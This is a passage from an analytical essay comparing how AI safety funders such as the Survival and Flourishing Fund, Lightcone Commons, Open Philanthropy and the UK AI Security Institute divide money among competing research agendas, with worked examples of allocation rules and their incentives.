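This result depends heavily on the assumption that the approaches are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them could be crucial, perhaps because the problem turns out to need the methods that companies already use, and that otherwise each has an independent 2% chance. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is crucial falls to 43%, and no number of approaches can raise it above 50%. The calculation also leaves out cost. At $2 million a year for a small team, 100 approaches would cost $200 million a year, and the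 funder would still have to recognise the crucial one. AE Studio hoped to pursue several neglected approaches itself, including some based on its work on brain-computer interfaces.

Other advocates of spreading funding argue that as money becomes plentiful, a funder's main risk shifts from backing the wrong projects to missing good ones that don't fit its ways of evaluating them. They therefore want many small, uncorrelated bets, including on people with very different ideas of what alignment is, and would judge the results after six to twelve months.

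A funder with few staff risks missing good projects. But a project isn't good just because it differs from all the others or would be useful in every possible future. An agenda worth 1 in all three worlds would be certain to help, yet the optimist would give it only 8% of the money, less than theory would get, even though theory is useless in two of the three worlds.

The argument for concentrating on one agenda is strongest if returns increase with funding. Some safety researchers suspect that alignment work lowers the risk of catastrophe only once it is mature, and that it takes a great deal of effort to mature. If so, half-finished work on five agendas would not lower the risk, and a funder should back whichever agenda fits the most likely route to advanced AI. But concentration also gives the worst result if the funder is wrong about the route, as the 24% for oversight alone shows.

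*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory, gives a different reason to narrow the field. It argues that future systems will probably be scaled-up versions of current ones, and that approaches which show no signs of working on today's models are unlikely to succeed later. A funder convinced by this argument should lower its scores for theory in every world. If theory is worthless whenever the argument is right, a funder who gives the argument a 70% chance of being right would cut theory's expected score to 0.36. Theory's share would fall to a little over 1% under the optimist's probabilities, but would still be 23% under the pessimist's.

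## How do evaluators who disagree divide one budget?

Dividing a budget in the best proportions takes one set of probabilities and one set of scores, and evaluators from different schools rarely agree on either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead lets each evaluator keep their own scores and direct part of the money. It calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process", because software works out where the money would go under many possible ways of splitting it among the evaluators.

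### From value curves to grants

Jaan Tallinn, who pays for most of the grants, chooses the evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders. The evaluator who struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 wrote in a published account of that round that Tallinn asked people he thought would be good at the job and chose the final group using some rules of thumb and some randomness. Tallinn wanted a variety of outlooks and a mix of newcomers and people who had served before. An application normally has to win a small advance, called a speculation grant, before the Recommenders consider it.

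Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest and vote on them. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about an organisation but can't direct money to it.

Each Recommender then draws a curve for each applicant they evaluate, showing how much good the next dollar would do. In 2021, Recommenders entered the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would stop being useful, and how the curve should bend between those two points. The curve was a straight line unless the Recommender bent it. On a straight line, if an applicant's first dollar is worth 10 and money stops being useful at $200,000, the next dollar after $100,000 is worth 5. Recommenders also drew a curve for an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round.

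In a series of long meetings, the Recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss. The software shows them where their curves differ most, and they can change their curves until a deadline near the end of the process.

Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each Recommender direct the first dollar, the next one, and so on. Recommenders therefore draw their own curves without knowing how much money they will control. In the 2021 round, the most influential Recommender directed about twice as much money as the least influential.

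The software then simulates the Recommenders taking turns, each giving $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most on that Recommender's curves. An applicant becomes less attractive as money comes in, so the Recommenders move on to others until the budget runs out. In 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the results before settling the final amounts.

Because the curves cover every possible grant size, the funder can decide on the total after seeing them. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every main round from late 2022 to 2026 distributed more than the fund had estimated. The curves can also guide other donors. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends additional grants to the same applicants, beyond what Tallinn was willing to fund.

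### Favourites and compromises

Suppose an agent theorist and an interpretability researcher can each direct $100,000. Three projects have applied, and each can use exactly $100,000. The theorist rates a theory project at 9, an evaluations project at 5 and an interpretability project at 0. The interpretability researcher rates them 0, 5 and 9, in the same order. Each rating is the good that $100,000 would do, and half the money would do half as much.

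| Project | Theorist's rating | Interpretability researcher's rating | Average | Money if they take turns | Money if a funder uses the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 5 | 5 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If the evaluators take turns choosing what to fund, they fund both favourites in full and have nothing left for the compromise. A funder who averages their ratings instead funds the compromise first and splits the rest between the favourites, which are tied.

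Averaging is better than taking turns by both judges' standards. The theorist and the interpretability researcher each get 9 units of good from taking turns and 9.5 from averaging (for the theorist, 5 from evaluations and 4.5 from half a theory project). The evaluations project benefits both judges, but each counts only their own half of the benefit when spending their own money.

They could reach the same result by agreeing to put $50,000 each into evaluations, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. If the theorist keeps it and the interpretability researcher spends everything on interpretability, the theorist gets 7 units and the interpretability researcher gets 11.5. The S-process makes such a deal easier to keep because the Recommenders talk to each other and can change their curves, but taking turns does not enforce the deal.

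The two methods fund different agendas only if the compromise is rated highly enough. If both judges rated evaluations at 4, its average would be below 4.5, and averaging, like the other method, would fund the two favourites.

For schools that share no common measure, taking turns has a big advantage over averaging, which depends on each judge's units, as it did for the donor with two moral views. If the interpretability researcher multiplied all their ratings by ten, averaging would give theory nothing. The turns wouldn't change, because each judge's ratings are compared only with that judge's other ratings.

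### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines averaging with turn-taking. Its software adds an artificial judge whose curves are the average of all the Recommenders' curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence, and this judge takes turns like everyone else. The artificial judge directed $1.69 million in 2024, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and $3.58 million in 2025, roughly a tenth of the money in each year.

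The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommendations, well above the estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Six Recommenders on the Main Track directed $14.97 million. Three on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, directed $13.99 million. Three on the Fairness Track, which looks for ways AI could help disadvantaged people, directed $1.8 million. All of them could fund any eligible applicant, and many funded applicants outside their own track.

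The fund had expected each of the two smaller tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million, but an average Freedom Track Recommender directed $4.7 million and an average Fairness Track Recommender directed $0.6 million. The amount a school receives can therefore depend as much on how far the funder trusts the school's supporters as on how highly those supporters rate it.

This table shows where some of the technical groups got their money, in thousands of dollars.

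| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Averaged judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| METR | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |
| Timaeus | 80 | 195 | 0 | 1 | 276 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two awards) | 43 | 161 | 0 | 40 | 244 |

MIRI got 97% of its award from the Freedom Track. The three people on that track were enough to make it one of the largest recipients in the round, even though it got nothing from the averaged judge. By contrast, FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, got 74% of its money from the averaged judge, which suggests that many Recommenders thought well of it but few would have chosen it first.

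However, these figures don't show that most Recommenders had a low opinion of MIRI. Two of the six Main Track Recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, run MIRI. They were the most likely of the six to favour it, but couldn't give it money if the conflict rule from 2021 still applied. The averaged judge also takes turns with everyone else, so it may have passed over MIRI because the Freedom Track was already giving it plenty. By then MIRI had also moved most of its effort from mathematics to policy and public communication, so its general support is weak evidence of what the Recommenders thought of agent foundations.

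Matching pledges are another possible explanation for FAR AI's result. Applicants could ask for part of their money as a matching pledge, which the fund pays only as other donors give. The software raised the ratings of applicants who did this, to reflect the outside money they would have to bring in. For $719,000 of its award, FAR AI chose the lowest rate available, 25 cents from the fund for every dollar raised elsewhere. It would have to raise almost $2.9 million from others to collect the full amount. The averaged judge's second-largest award went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had chosen the same rate for most of its money. Some of the apparent consensus may therefore be an effect of the matching scheme.

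Of the 88 recommendations listed, 30 got their money from a single track. The fund says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

### What applicants gain by asking for more

A funding process also changes how applicants behave. In his account of the 2021 round, the evaluator listed what would help an organisation get money, but stressed that these weren't things he wanted organisations to do. The list included applying even if their chances looked poor, asking for a lot, and making a credible case that they could spend it. It also included telling a story of impact that fitted a familiar category, and getting to know insiders without getting so close that a conflict of interest ruled them out.

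Applicants can get more money by asking for more because of the shape of the curves. Suppose a Recommender has $300,000 for two equally good applicants whose first dollars are worth the same. One says it can use $200,000 and the other $1 million. On straight-line curves, the next dollar to each is worth the same when the smaller applicant has $50,000 and the larger one $250,000. If the smaller applicant finds a use for another $200,000, its share rises to about $86,000, though its best work hasn't changed. A Recommender can bend the curve to correct for this, but the evaluator thought he and his colleagues had not come close to correcting for it fully.

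The effect favours agendas that can use more money. An interpretability group can nearly always make a case for more computing power and engineers, while a three-person theory group may have no good use for a second million dollars.

Familiarity probably mattered as much. Most of the 2021 money went to organisations that advertised their connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through evidence and careful reasoning. The fund has no formal link to the movement, and the evaluator doesn't consider himself a member, but most of the other Recommenders thought in terms similar to the movement's. He felt that he and one like-minded colleague had mostly failed to get their objections across. Taking turns protects a minority view only if the funder has recruited someone who holds it.

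Money was so plentiful in 2021 that the test was nearly pass or fail. An applicant mostly had to persuade one Recommender that a grant would be better than saving the money. Any Recommender given the whole budget would have returned much of it. By 2026, the same evaluator would have been happy to see his choices get far more money than the round had. An applicant now has to be near the top of someone's list, so one enthusiastic Recommender helps more than several mildly favourable ones.

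### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks in 2026 and again had 12 Recommenders. It added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own Recommenders and $2 million to $4 million in funding.

About 200 applications reached the main round, up from about 120 the year before, but the fund still asked each Recommender to spend about 30 hours. The evaluator from 2021, now in his fourth round, spent more than that, as he always had. He wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in their head and that the process was clearly breaking down, though he still thought well of it overall.

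He agreed with another Recommender's public criticism, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). That Recommender had been told to spend one hour in total looking at the top of 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4, or about 20 seconds per application. He thinks he read none in full, and says that Recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Decisions come five months after the deadline, and an applicant's plans can change in that time.

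The organisers replied that Recommenders had to skim all 200 but form opinions on only 50, and that the fund had approved over $8 million of speculation grants in April and May to get money out sooner. Forming 50 opinions in 30 hours still allows an average of 36 minutes for each, including time spent in meetings.

If each of the 12 Recommenders spent 30 hours, the main round's $63 million works out to $175,000 per hour of their time. At 100 hours each, the figure would still be over $50,000. The job listing at Coefficient Giving implied a minimum of $5,000 an hour. The comparison is a little unfair, since 30 to 40 advisers had already screened the applications for speculation grants. But no Recommender can spend 100 hours on every theory group, as Daniel Dewey did on MIRI.

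The curves can also fail to express what a Recommender thinks. The critic noticed that one colleague's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed some of them after the critic objected. Someone who may have been that colleague commented that the curves made more sense in context. The critic suspected that many of the other errors were harder to spot. Several Recommenders had probably left the settings for matching pledges at their default values.

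For a funder who wants to fill gaps, his most important complaint is that Recommenders give too little thought to who else would fund an organisation. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, already fully funds some organisations. A grant to one of them may only save Good Ventures money, so its marginal value is lower than the quality of the work suggests. Recommenders need to lower their curves in such cases, but they usually lack the information professional grantmakers have about what others plan to give.

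He still guessed that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could do with the same budget. He blamed the shortfall on how the fund runs the process, and liked the basic idea of evaluators competing to persuade the funders.

A companion essay, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, compares the approach with an ordinary foundation. A foundation's staff can follow a grantee for years, make funding conditional on changes to its plans, and fund sensitive work in private. They can also decide that a project should exist and look for people to do it. One grantmaker commented that each grant of this kind takes days to months of work, which is a lot to risk without a promised budget. Recommenders who serve for one round would struggle to start an organisation like Resolution.

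The fund does have some institutional memory because, as an organiser pointed out, three to six Recommenders usually return each year and its paid staff stay on. The essay also argues that the S-process may not protect donors from being misled, because Recommenders compete to please the funder and so have reason to tell the funder what they want to hear. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the software, replied that Recommenders with different worldviews criticise each other's evaluations, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and so present a united front to the donor.

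### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has since built a second version for many funders at once, which he announced in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. At the launch, Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, Moskovitz about $5 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $2 million. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and the forecast later rose to $45 million. The platform was due to recommend its first grants by about October 23, 2026, so they are too recent to have shown many results.

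Every participant enters a funding order, the sequence in which they would spend money if they were the only funder. For example, an evaluator might fund one theory group until the next dollar would be worth as much at an interpretability group, then fund both until a third project looks as good. Funders can also list evaluators in their orders. A donor might follow one evaluator for the first $500,000 and split the next $500,000 between two evaluators.

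Funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million would give an interpretability group up to $100,000, and a funder with $2 million would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 five to one, so the large funder pays about $83,000 and the small one about $17,000. The small funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

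The small funder could also leave the group off its list and save $67,000, and the group would still get $100,000 from the large funder. So a funder has some reason to hide its interest in a popular project and spend its money where nobody else will. By default, all the funders and evaluators can see each order, which makes this easier to notice. Nobody pays until every funder has approved the final result, and Habryka can remove a funder if the revisions keep cycling without agreement.

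Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, so they can specialise. This should relieve the strain at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also leaves fewer people comparing theory with interpretability, because an evaluator who ranks only theory projects doesn't assess the others. The donor has to make that comparison by deciding how much money to entrust to each specialist. Habryka suggests that a donor without a trusted evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluators' work, and that one who wants to choose projects directly spend about 50 hours.

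Ten hours is enough to tell whether an evaluator argues carefully, but probably not whether their school of thought is right, so the outcome depends on who the evaluators are. Seven were confirmed at the launch. Two of them, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were from MIRI, and Habryka described none of the seven as an interpretability researcher. He hoped to add people from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Funders can also bring their own evaluators, who may use pseudonyms.

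Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%, so a $100,000 grant costs a donor $105,000. Donors who give large amounts pay less. If $20 million went through evaluators, they would share $400,000. The pay should attract better people and buy more of their time. But an evaluator earns nothing for advising a donor to save the money, however good that advice is, and evaluators earn more by persuading donors than by helping them choose between equally persuasive evaluators.

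### When the one enthusiast is wrong

Letting one enthusiast decide is a good rule if the worst a grant can do is waste money, but some projects can do harm, for instance by making AI systems more capable without making them safer. The essay on S-process giving briefly mentions the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be whoever most overestimates the benefits.

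Suppose a project is harmful, and each of 12 Recommenders has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for an excellent one. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 72%. If funding required a majority of the Recommenders, the chance of funding the project would be about one in 20,000. But the same figures apply to a brilliant, unfamiliar project whose value each Recommender has a 10% chance of seeing, so a majority rule would almost never fund it.

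Suppose that one unfamiliar project in ten is harmful, the rest do some good, and Recommenders are equally likely to be enthusiastic about either kind. Funding any project that excites one Recommender then does more good than harm, unless the average harmful project does more than nine times as much harm as the average good project does good. Harm on that scale seems unlikely for most theoretical and interpretability work, but it is easier to imagine for work that could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

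The Recommenders discuss the applications before judging them, so their judgments are not entirely independent. One of the standard questions in 2021 was whether a project could backfire. Recommenders can also publicly disown a recommendation. In 2025 they disowned only two of the 88, perhaps because they saw little harm in the others or disliked criticising colleagues in public.

One of these grants was $667,000 to Ovelle Bio, a company that at least two Recommenders disowned. The averaged judge still gave it $108,000, because strong support from some Recommenders can outweigh indifference or opposition from others. So moving money to the averaged judge wouldn't reliably stop a harmful grant. To do that, a Recommender's objection has to count separately from a low rating.

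Schools often disagree about which research is dangerous, so if any one of the 12 evaluators could veto a grant, a single sceptic could stop the funding of a whole school. A funder could instead treat two or more serious objections as a reason to investigate for itself before paying. The S-process allows this because Tallinn makes the final decision on his own grants.

On Lightcone Commons, nobody can stop another funder's grant. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to use the same platform, and a veto would probably drive some of them away. But without a veto, a harmful project needs only one willing funder. If 30 people judged independently instead of 12, the chance that at least one would wrongly see the harmful project as excellent would rise from 72% to 96%.

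## What does a request for proposals do to the comparison?

Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund start from whatever applicants send in. A funder that issues a request for proposals (RFP) first publishes a list of the research it wants, so its staff do much of the comparison between schools while writing the list. They decide how much room to give agent theory relative to interpretability before they read any applications, which then mostly compete with others responding to the same list.

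The funder still has to compare research agendas that share no common measure, but it does so once, for whole topics, before anyone has proposed a particular project or named the people who would do it.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical research over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Its staff consulted technical advisers and drew up 21 research areas in five clusters. They starred eight that they were especially eager to fund and put a dagger next to three for which they set a high bar.

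| Cluster | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tests of safety techniques | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Deceptive or hidden misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Transparency of models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Principled prediction of how models behave | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Transparency, which includes interpretability, has the most research areas, but Open Philanthropy starred only one, practical applications. It explained that interpretability had found few real uses and had rarely beaten methods that ignore a model's internals. It also asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied way of finding features. A request for proposals lets a funder fill gaps like this without finding each researcher itself.

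Open Philanthropy wanted the call both to make agents of roughly human ability safe and to find techniques that could scale to superintelligence. It wanted the first because it thought AI might automate most office work within a few years, and it pointed out that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety rules. But most techniques that might help with such agents assume that the AI can't completely outsmart its overseers. Open Philanthropy expected many of them to break down later, and thought that lasting ones would probably need fundamental research toward a more principled theory of AI behaviour.

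Judging by the stars, the nearer aim mattered more. The cluster on principled prediction has only one starred area, which concerns estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour from a model's internals. The one area devoted to new ways of aligning superintelligence has a dagger. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that basic research often takes years or decades to become useful, but hoped that slower AI progress, or AI assistants that speed up the research, might still leave enough time.

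Agent theory has no area of its own and appears under conceptual work on AI risk, which has a dagger. Open Philanthropy wrote only that it "may also be interested" in foundational research on agency. In the separate area for theory about how networks learn, it required researchers to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims, and it preferred experiments to mathematics wherever experiments could answer the question. Regret bounds like Kosoy's would have had difficulty qualifying there. Open Philanthropy did cite Kosoy's defence of her agenda as an example of the conceptual writing it wanted.

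Other subjects were missing because they had calls of their own, including AI governance and the testing of models for dangerous capabilities.

### Why some topics faced a high bar

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), the detailed guide to the list, gives two kinds of reason for the daggers, one about the research and one about the funder. It says that conceptual work and new, more transparent kinds of model have long appealed to people "out of proportion to" their tractability, and that new agendas for superintelligence have failed to make clear progress. It also says that Open Philanthropy's staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

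Reviewers' lack of expertise in a field can justify a high bar for it, even if its good proposals are worth more than those in other fields. Suppose that one in ten theory proposals is worth 20 units of good, half of all interpretability proposals are worth 6, and the rest in both fields are worth nothing. Reviewers who know interpretability well approve 90% of its good proposals and 10% of its bad ones, so the average approved grant is worth 5.4 units. They know theory less well and approve 80% of its good proposals and 30% of its bad ones, so the average approved grant is worth about 4.6.

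If a reviewer who knew theory cut the mistaken approvals to 10%, the average theory grant would be worth 9.4 units, far more than the interpretability grant. The funder in this example would gain more from finding that reviewer than from discouraging theorists. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not claim that the areas on it were the most important.

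The worked portfolio gives a rough idea of how much such a bias can matter. If the optimistic funder, who gives the hard world a 15% chance, struck theory off the list, it would lose 7% of the good its money could do. The pessimist, who gives the hard world a 50% chance, would lose 52%. So an omission that seems minor to the people who wrote the list can seem serious to a funder with different probabilities.

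### Three hundred words

Applicants to the 2025 call first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and invite the strongest applicants to send a fuller plan and budget. A short video call was usually enough to decide on a small grant, and Open Philanthropy hoped to decide on all grants within about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and could pay for anything from commercial model access to launching a new research organisation.

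Open Philanthropy reviewed applications as they arrived and could spend more than $40 million, so applicants mostly had to meet a standard rather than compete with one another. The stars and daggers raised or lowered that standard for each topic, and may therefore have affected the final mix of grants more than any comparison between two applications did.

Short applications also suit some schools better than others. Someone applying to work on a starred topic could assume reviewers already knew the problem and thought it important, while an agent theorist had to explain the problem, its importance and the project in the same 300 words.

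### A list sorted by discipline

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for the Alignment Project, a government programme that companies and philanthropists help to fund. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and the other is to design systems that don't try. The document organises its research questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggests that readers go straight to their own field.

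An economist reading Open Philanthropy's list would have had to work out which of the 21 areas, if any, economics could help with. The Institute had already done much of that work. It also invited proposals on problems it had not listed and directed applicants to other lists, including those from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research.

Both funders wrote in the most detail about what their own people knew. The Institute warned applicants that the most detailed areas were often those its staff or collaborators had worked on, and that the detail did not indicate importance. Open Philanthropy's familiarity with a topic, by contrast, affected how high a bar it set for that topic.

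*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed all of them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets and explain more clearly how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

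About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of those succeeded, so most of the comparing happened at the first cut. The funder still had to compare mathematicians with cognitive scientists at that stage, even though the questions were sorted by discipline. The five criteria also left plenty of room for judgement, because feasibility and innovation often conflict, much as accuracy and scope do in Kuhn's list. A different weighting could have produced a different shortlist.

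The Institute described three of the winners to show how varied they were. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, will develop Scientist AI, one of the techniques that Dung and Mai compared. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The economists' project would be hard to place on Open Philanthropy's list, but three examples chosen for their range can't show what a typical project looks like.

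The programme began with over £15 million and reached £27 million when new partners joined, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to Business Today, OpenAI said that its money would not influence the selection and would only allow more vetted projects to be funded. At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects. If OpenAI's account is right, these are projects that the reviewers thought good enough but that might otherwise have gone unfunded.

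When it announced the winners, the Institute expected to open another round in the summer of 2026. It now says on the website for *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. An economist who spent the spring preparing a proposal for the second round may now have to adapt it to another funder's list of topics.

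### Broad calls and narrow ones

A funder can postpone the comparison between schools by writing a very broad request for proposals. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invited technical research that would help people understand, predict and control the risks of the most advanced AI systems. It offered grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another, for projects of one to three years. Almost any school could describe its work in these terms, so the reviewers have to do most of the comparing.

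Schmidt Sciences also helped fund a very narrow call. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation asked for research on the risks of large groups of AI agents deployed by different people or companies. ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The foundation argued that making each model safe is not enough if the danger can come from how the models interact.

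Here the funder compared threat models when it decided to hold the call. Reviewers do not have to weigh the applications against an interpretability project, and a researcher who thinks that one deceptive model could cause a catastrophe has little reason to apply. Reviewers can concentrate on the quality of the work, which experts in one subject are better able to judge.

A mistake about the threat model would affect every grant in the call, though the $10 million budget limits the harm. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) caps grants at $1 million for up to two years, so the budget would pay for at least ten projects. A narrow call of this size is a sensible hedge for a funder that already supports other agendas, but a poor way to spend a whole budget. The foundation expected to tell applicants its decisions in autumn 2026.

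### What calls do well

The strongest argument for calls is that they reach people whom grantmakers don't know. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from researchers who had barely thought about its topics, because it had seen many people switch into safety research and do useful work. The Alignment Project supports this argument better than any other call, since no grantmaker could have contacted 466 institutions one by one. But the number of applications doesn't show how many applicants were new to alignment, or how many will keep working on it after their grants end.

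Requests for proposals also make reviewing faster, at least in the early stages. If 800 people each sent 300 words, a reviewer could read them all at an ordinary speed in about 16 hours. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders could not read 200 much longer applications in that time.

Some of the work this saves is just done earlier, when the funder writes the call. According to MATS, Coefficient's technical team usually needs time-consuming literature reviews and the opinions of many outsiders to write one section of a call, and the 2025 call had 21 areas. This preparation takes the same time however many people apply, so it is worthwhile if a call attracts hundreds of applications but not if it attracts ten.

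The deadline also concentrates the remaining work. Open Philanthropy closed its call in April 2025 but kept the form open until July for people it had asked to revise and resubmit their ideas. It warned them to expect slower replies because most of the staff involved had moved on to other stages of the project.

Published criteria help applicants too. For example, Open Philanthropy required anyone designing a more transparent kind of model to eventually build one at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and to test whether it was easier to interpret. Applicants can check whether their plans meet this requirement, and critics can argue that it is wrong. The stars and daggers also showed outsiders which topics Open Philanthropy favoured, much more clearly than a list of finished grants does.

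### Unlisted schools and relabelled work

Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research outside its 21 areas but gave priority to research within them. A researcher working outside those areas may reasonably decide not to apply. The funder would then see few applications from that researcher's school of thought and might conclude that it has little to offer.

Others will relabel their projects to fit the request. An agent theorist could describe a project on how goals arise as a study of inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that training tends to find. Open Philanthropy did not mark that area with a dagger, and its guide included questions about how an AI might come to have long-term goals. If an honest description has a 5% chance of winning $300,000 and the relabelled one has a 15% chance, relabelling is worth $30,000 on average, for perhaps a day of rewriting.

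Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers relabel their work to fit a request for proposals. The closest evidence is the 2021 evaluator's remark that applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund did better if their story fitted a familiar category. This shows that applicants had a reason to relabel their work, but not that they did.

Relabelling does no harm if the work changes too, and the call has succeeded if the theorist starts studying trained networks. If only the title changes, the funder pays for agent theory while believing it has bought something else, and will draw the wrong lesson from the work even if the theory is good. Open Philanthropy described its call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for funding, but a count of applications by topic would not separate real interest in a topic from willingness to use its name.

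Funders can make it harder for applicants to relabel their projects. Open Philanthropy reserved the right to ask applicants how their proposals related to its two aims, though a good writer can answer that question for almost any project. Its rule that theorists must check their claims against real networks is much harder to get around. But the rule also excludes honest theorists whose methods involve no experiments, so a stricter test would exclude more of the schools that are hardest to compare. A simpler check would be to compare what grantees publish before and after the call.

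### Calls for founders

A request for proposals depends on someone being ready to do the work. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a team leader at Coefficient wrote that most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI probably have no significant project behind them. He blamed this mainly on a lack of promising applications. His examples included tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use and technology for verifying international treaties on AI. His account suggests that a funder can't get everything it wants by waiting for applications. It isn't direct evidence that lists of topics put people off, since the shortage might be just as bad without them.

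Coefficient Giving's alternative to a request for proposals is "active grantmaking", in which staff decide what organisation should exist, find someone to run it and persuade that person to take the money. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, which is partly why Coefficient paused its call for AI governance proposals. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient would have preferred to do both active grantmaking and the call. It expects to open more calls on AI governance but has not decided when.

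A commenter who has served as a Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that so much staff time was necessary. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and said the fund's temporary evaluators moved millions of dollars to groups like them after a month or two of work. The Coefficient author replied that such groups might fall below its bar, might want other donors for the sake of independence, or might be waiting for someone to review them. The two were partly talking about different tasks. Someone who already knows the field can quickly recognise a good existing organisation, but reviewing won't produce applications from organisations that don't exist yet.

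Requests for proposals may now account for a small part of Coefficient Giving's technical grants. The $40 million planned for the 2025 call was roughly a quarter of the more than $150 million that its technical team granted that year, and the 2026 grant to Resolution was four times that $40 million. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after first talking with him, while applicants to the 2025 call could expect to wait about two months.

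A published list also records the funder's opinions at one moment. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy described AI agents that still failed at many tasks an expert could finish in a day. About a year later, Coefficient's team leader wrote that many employees of the leading AI companies expected AI research to be fully automated within a year or two. A slow research topic could become much less valuable in that time.

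Applicants bear some of the harm when a funder changes its mind. Coefficient Giving closed a call for work on AI and forecasting in early February 2026 and announced less than three weeks later that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It promised to evaluate the proposals it already had, but expected to fund fewer than it had announced.

In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects. Coefficient considers a shortage of talented people the main bottleneck. *About Project Tailwind* explains that it is also using talent scouts, rewards for successful referrals and direct approaches, so it doesn't rely on people finding the list themselves. Funding starts at $200,000 for developing an idea and can exceed $200 million for an established team or an exceptional group of founders.

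Tailwind also has a list, but it was compiled differently. In *Build something important*, Coefficient says that each idea is endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund it, and that the list is far from comprehensive. One grantmaker can therefore put an idea on the list, much as one Recommender can fund an applicant in the S-process. But the grantmakers all work for the same organisation, so the list still omits any school that has persuaded none of them.

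Founders with other ideas can propose them. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* about Tailwind acknowledges that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions, and Coefficient expects the best founders to have strong opinions of their own. Coefficient doesn't promise to answer every submission, and it automatically discards those with no direct connection to catastrophic AI risk and those its systems identify as AI-generated. The filter may discourage people from sending the same project to ten funders under ten names, but it can't detect relabeling done by hand. Coefficient invites promising candidates to send a proposal with their track record and plans. The strongest can go straight to a short pitch meeting, where a founder from an unlisted school of thought would have to win over at least one grantmaker.

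## Can a funder back researchers instead of judging their agendas?

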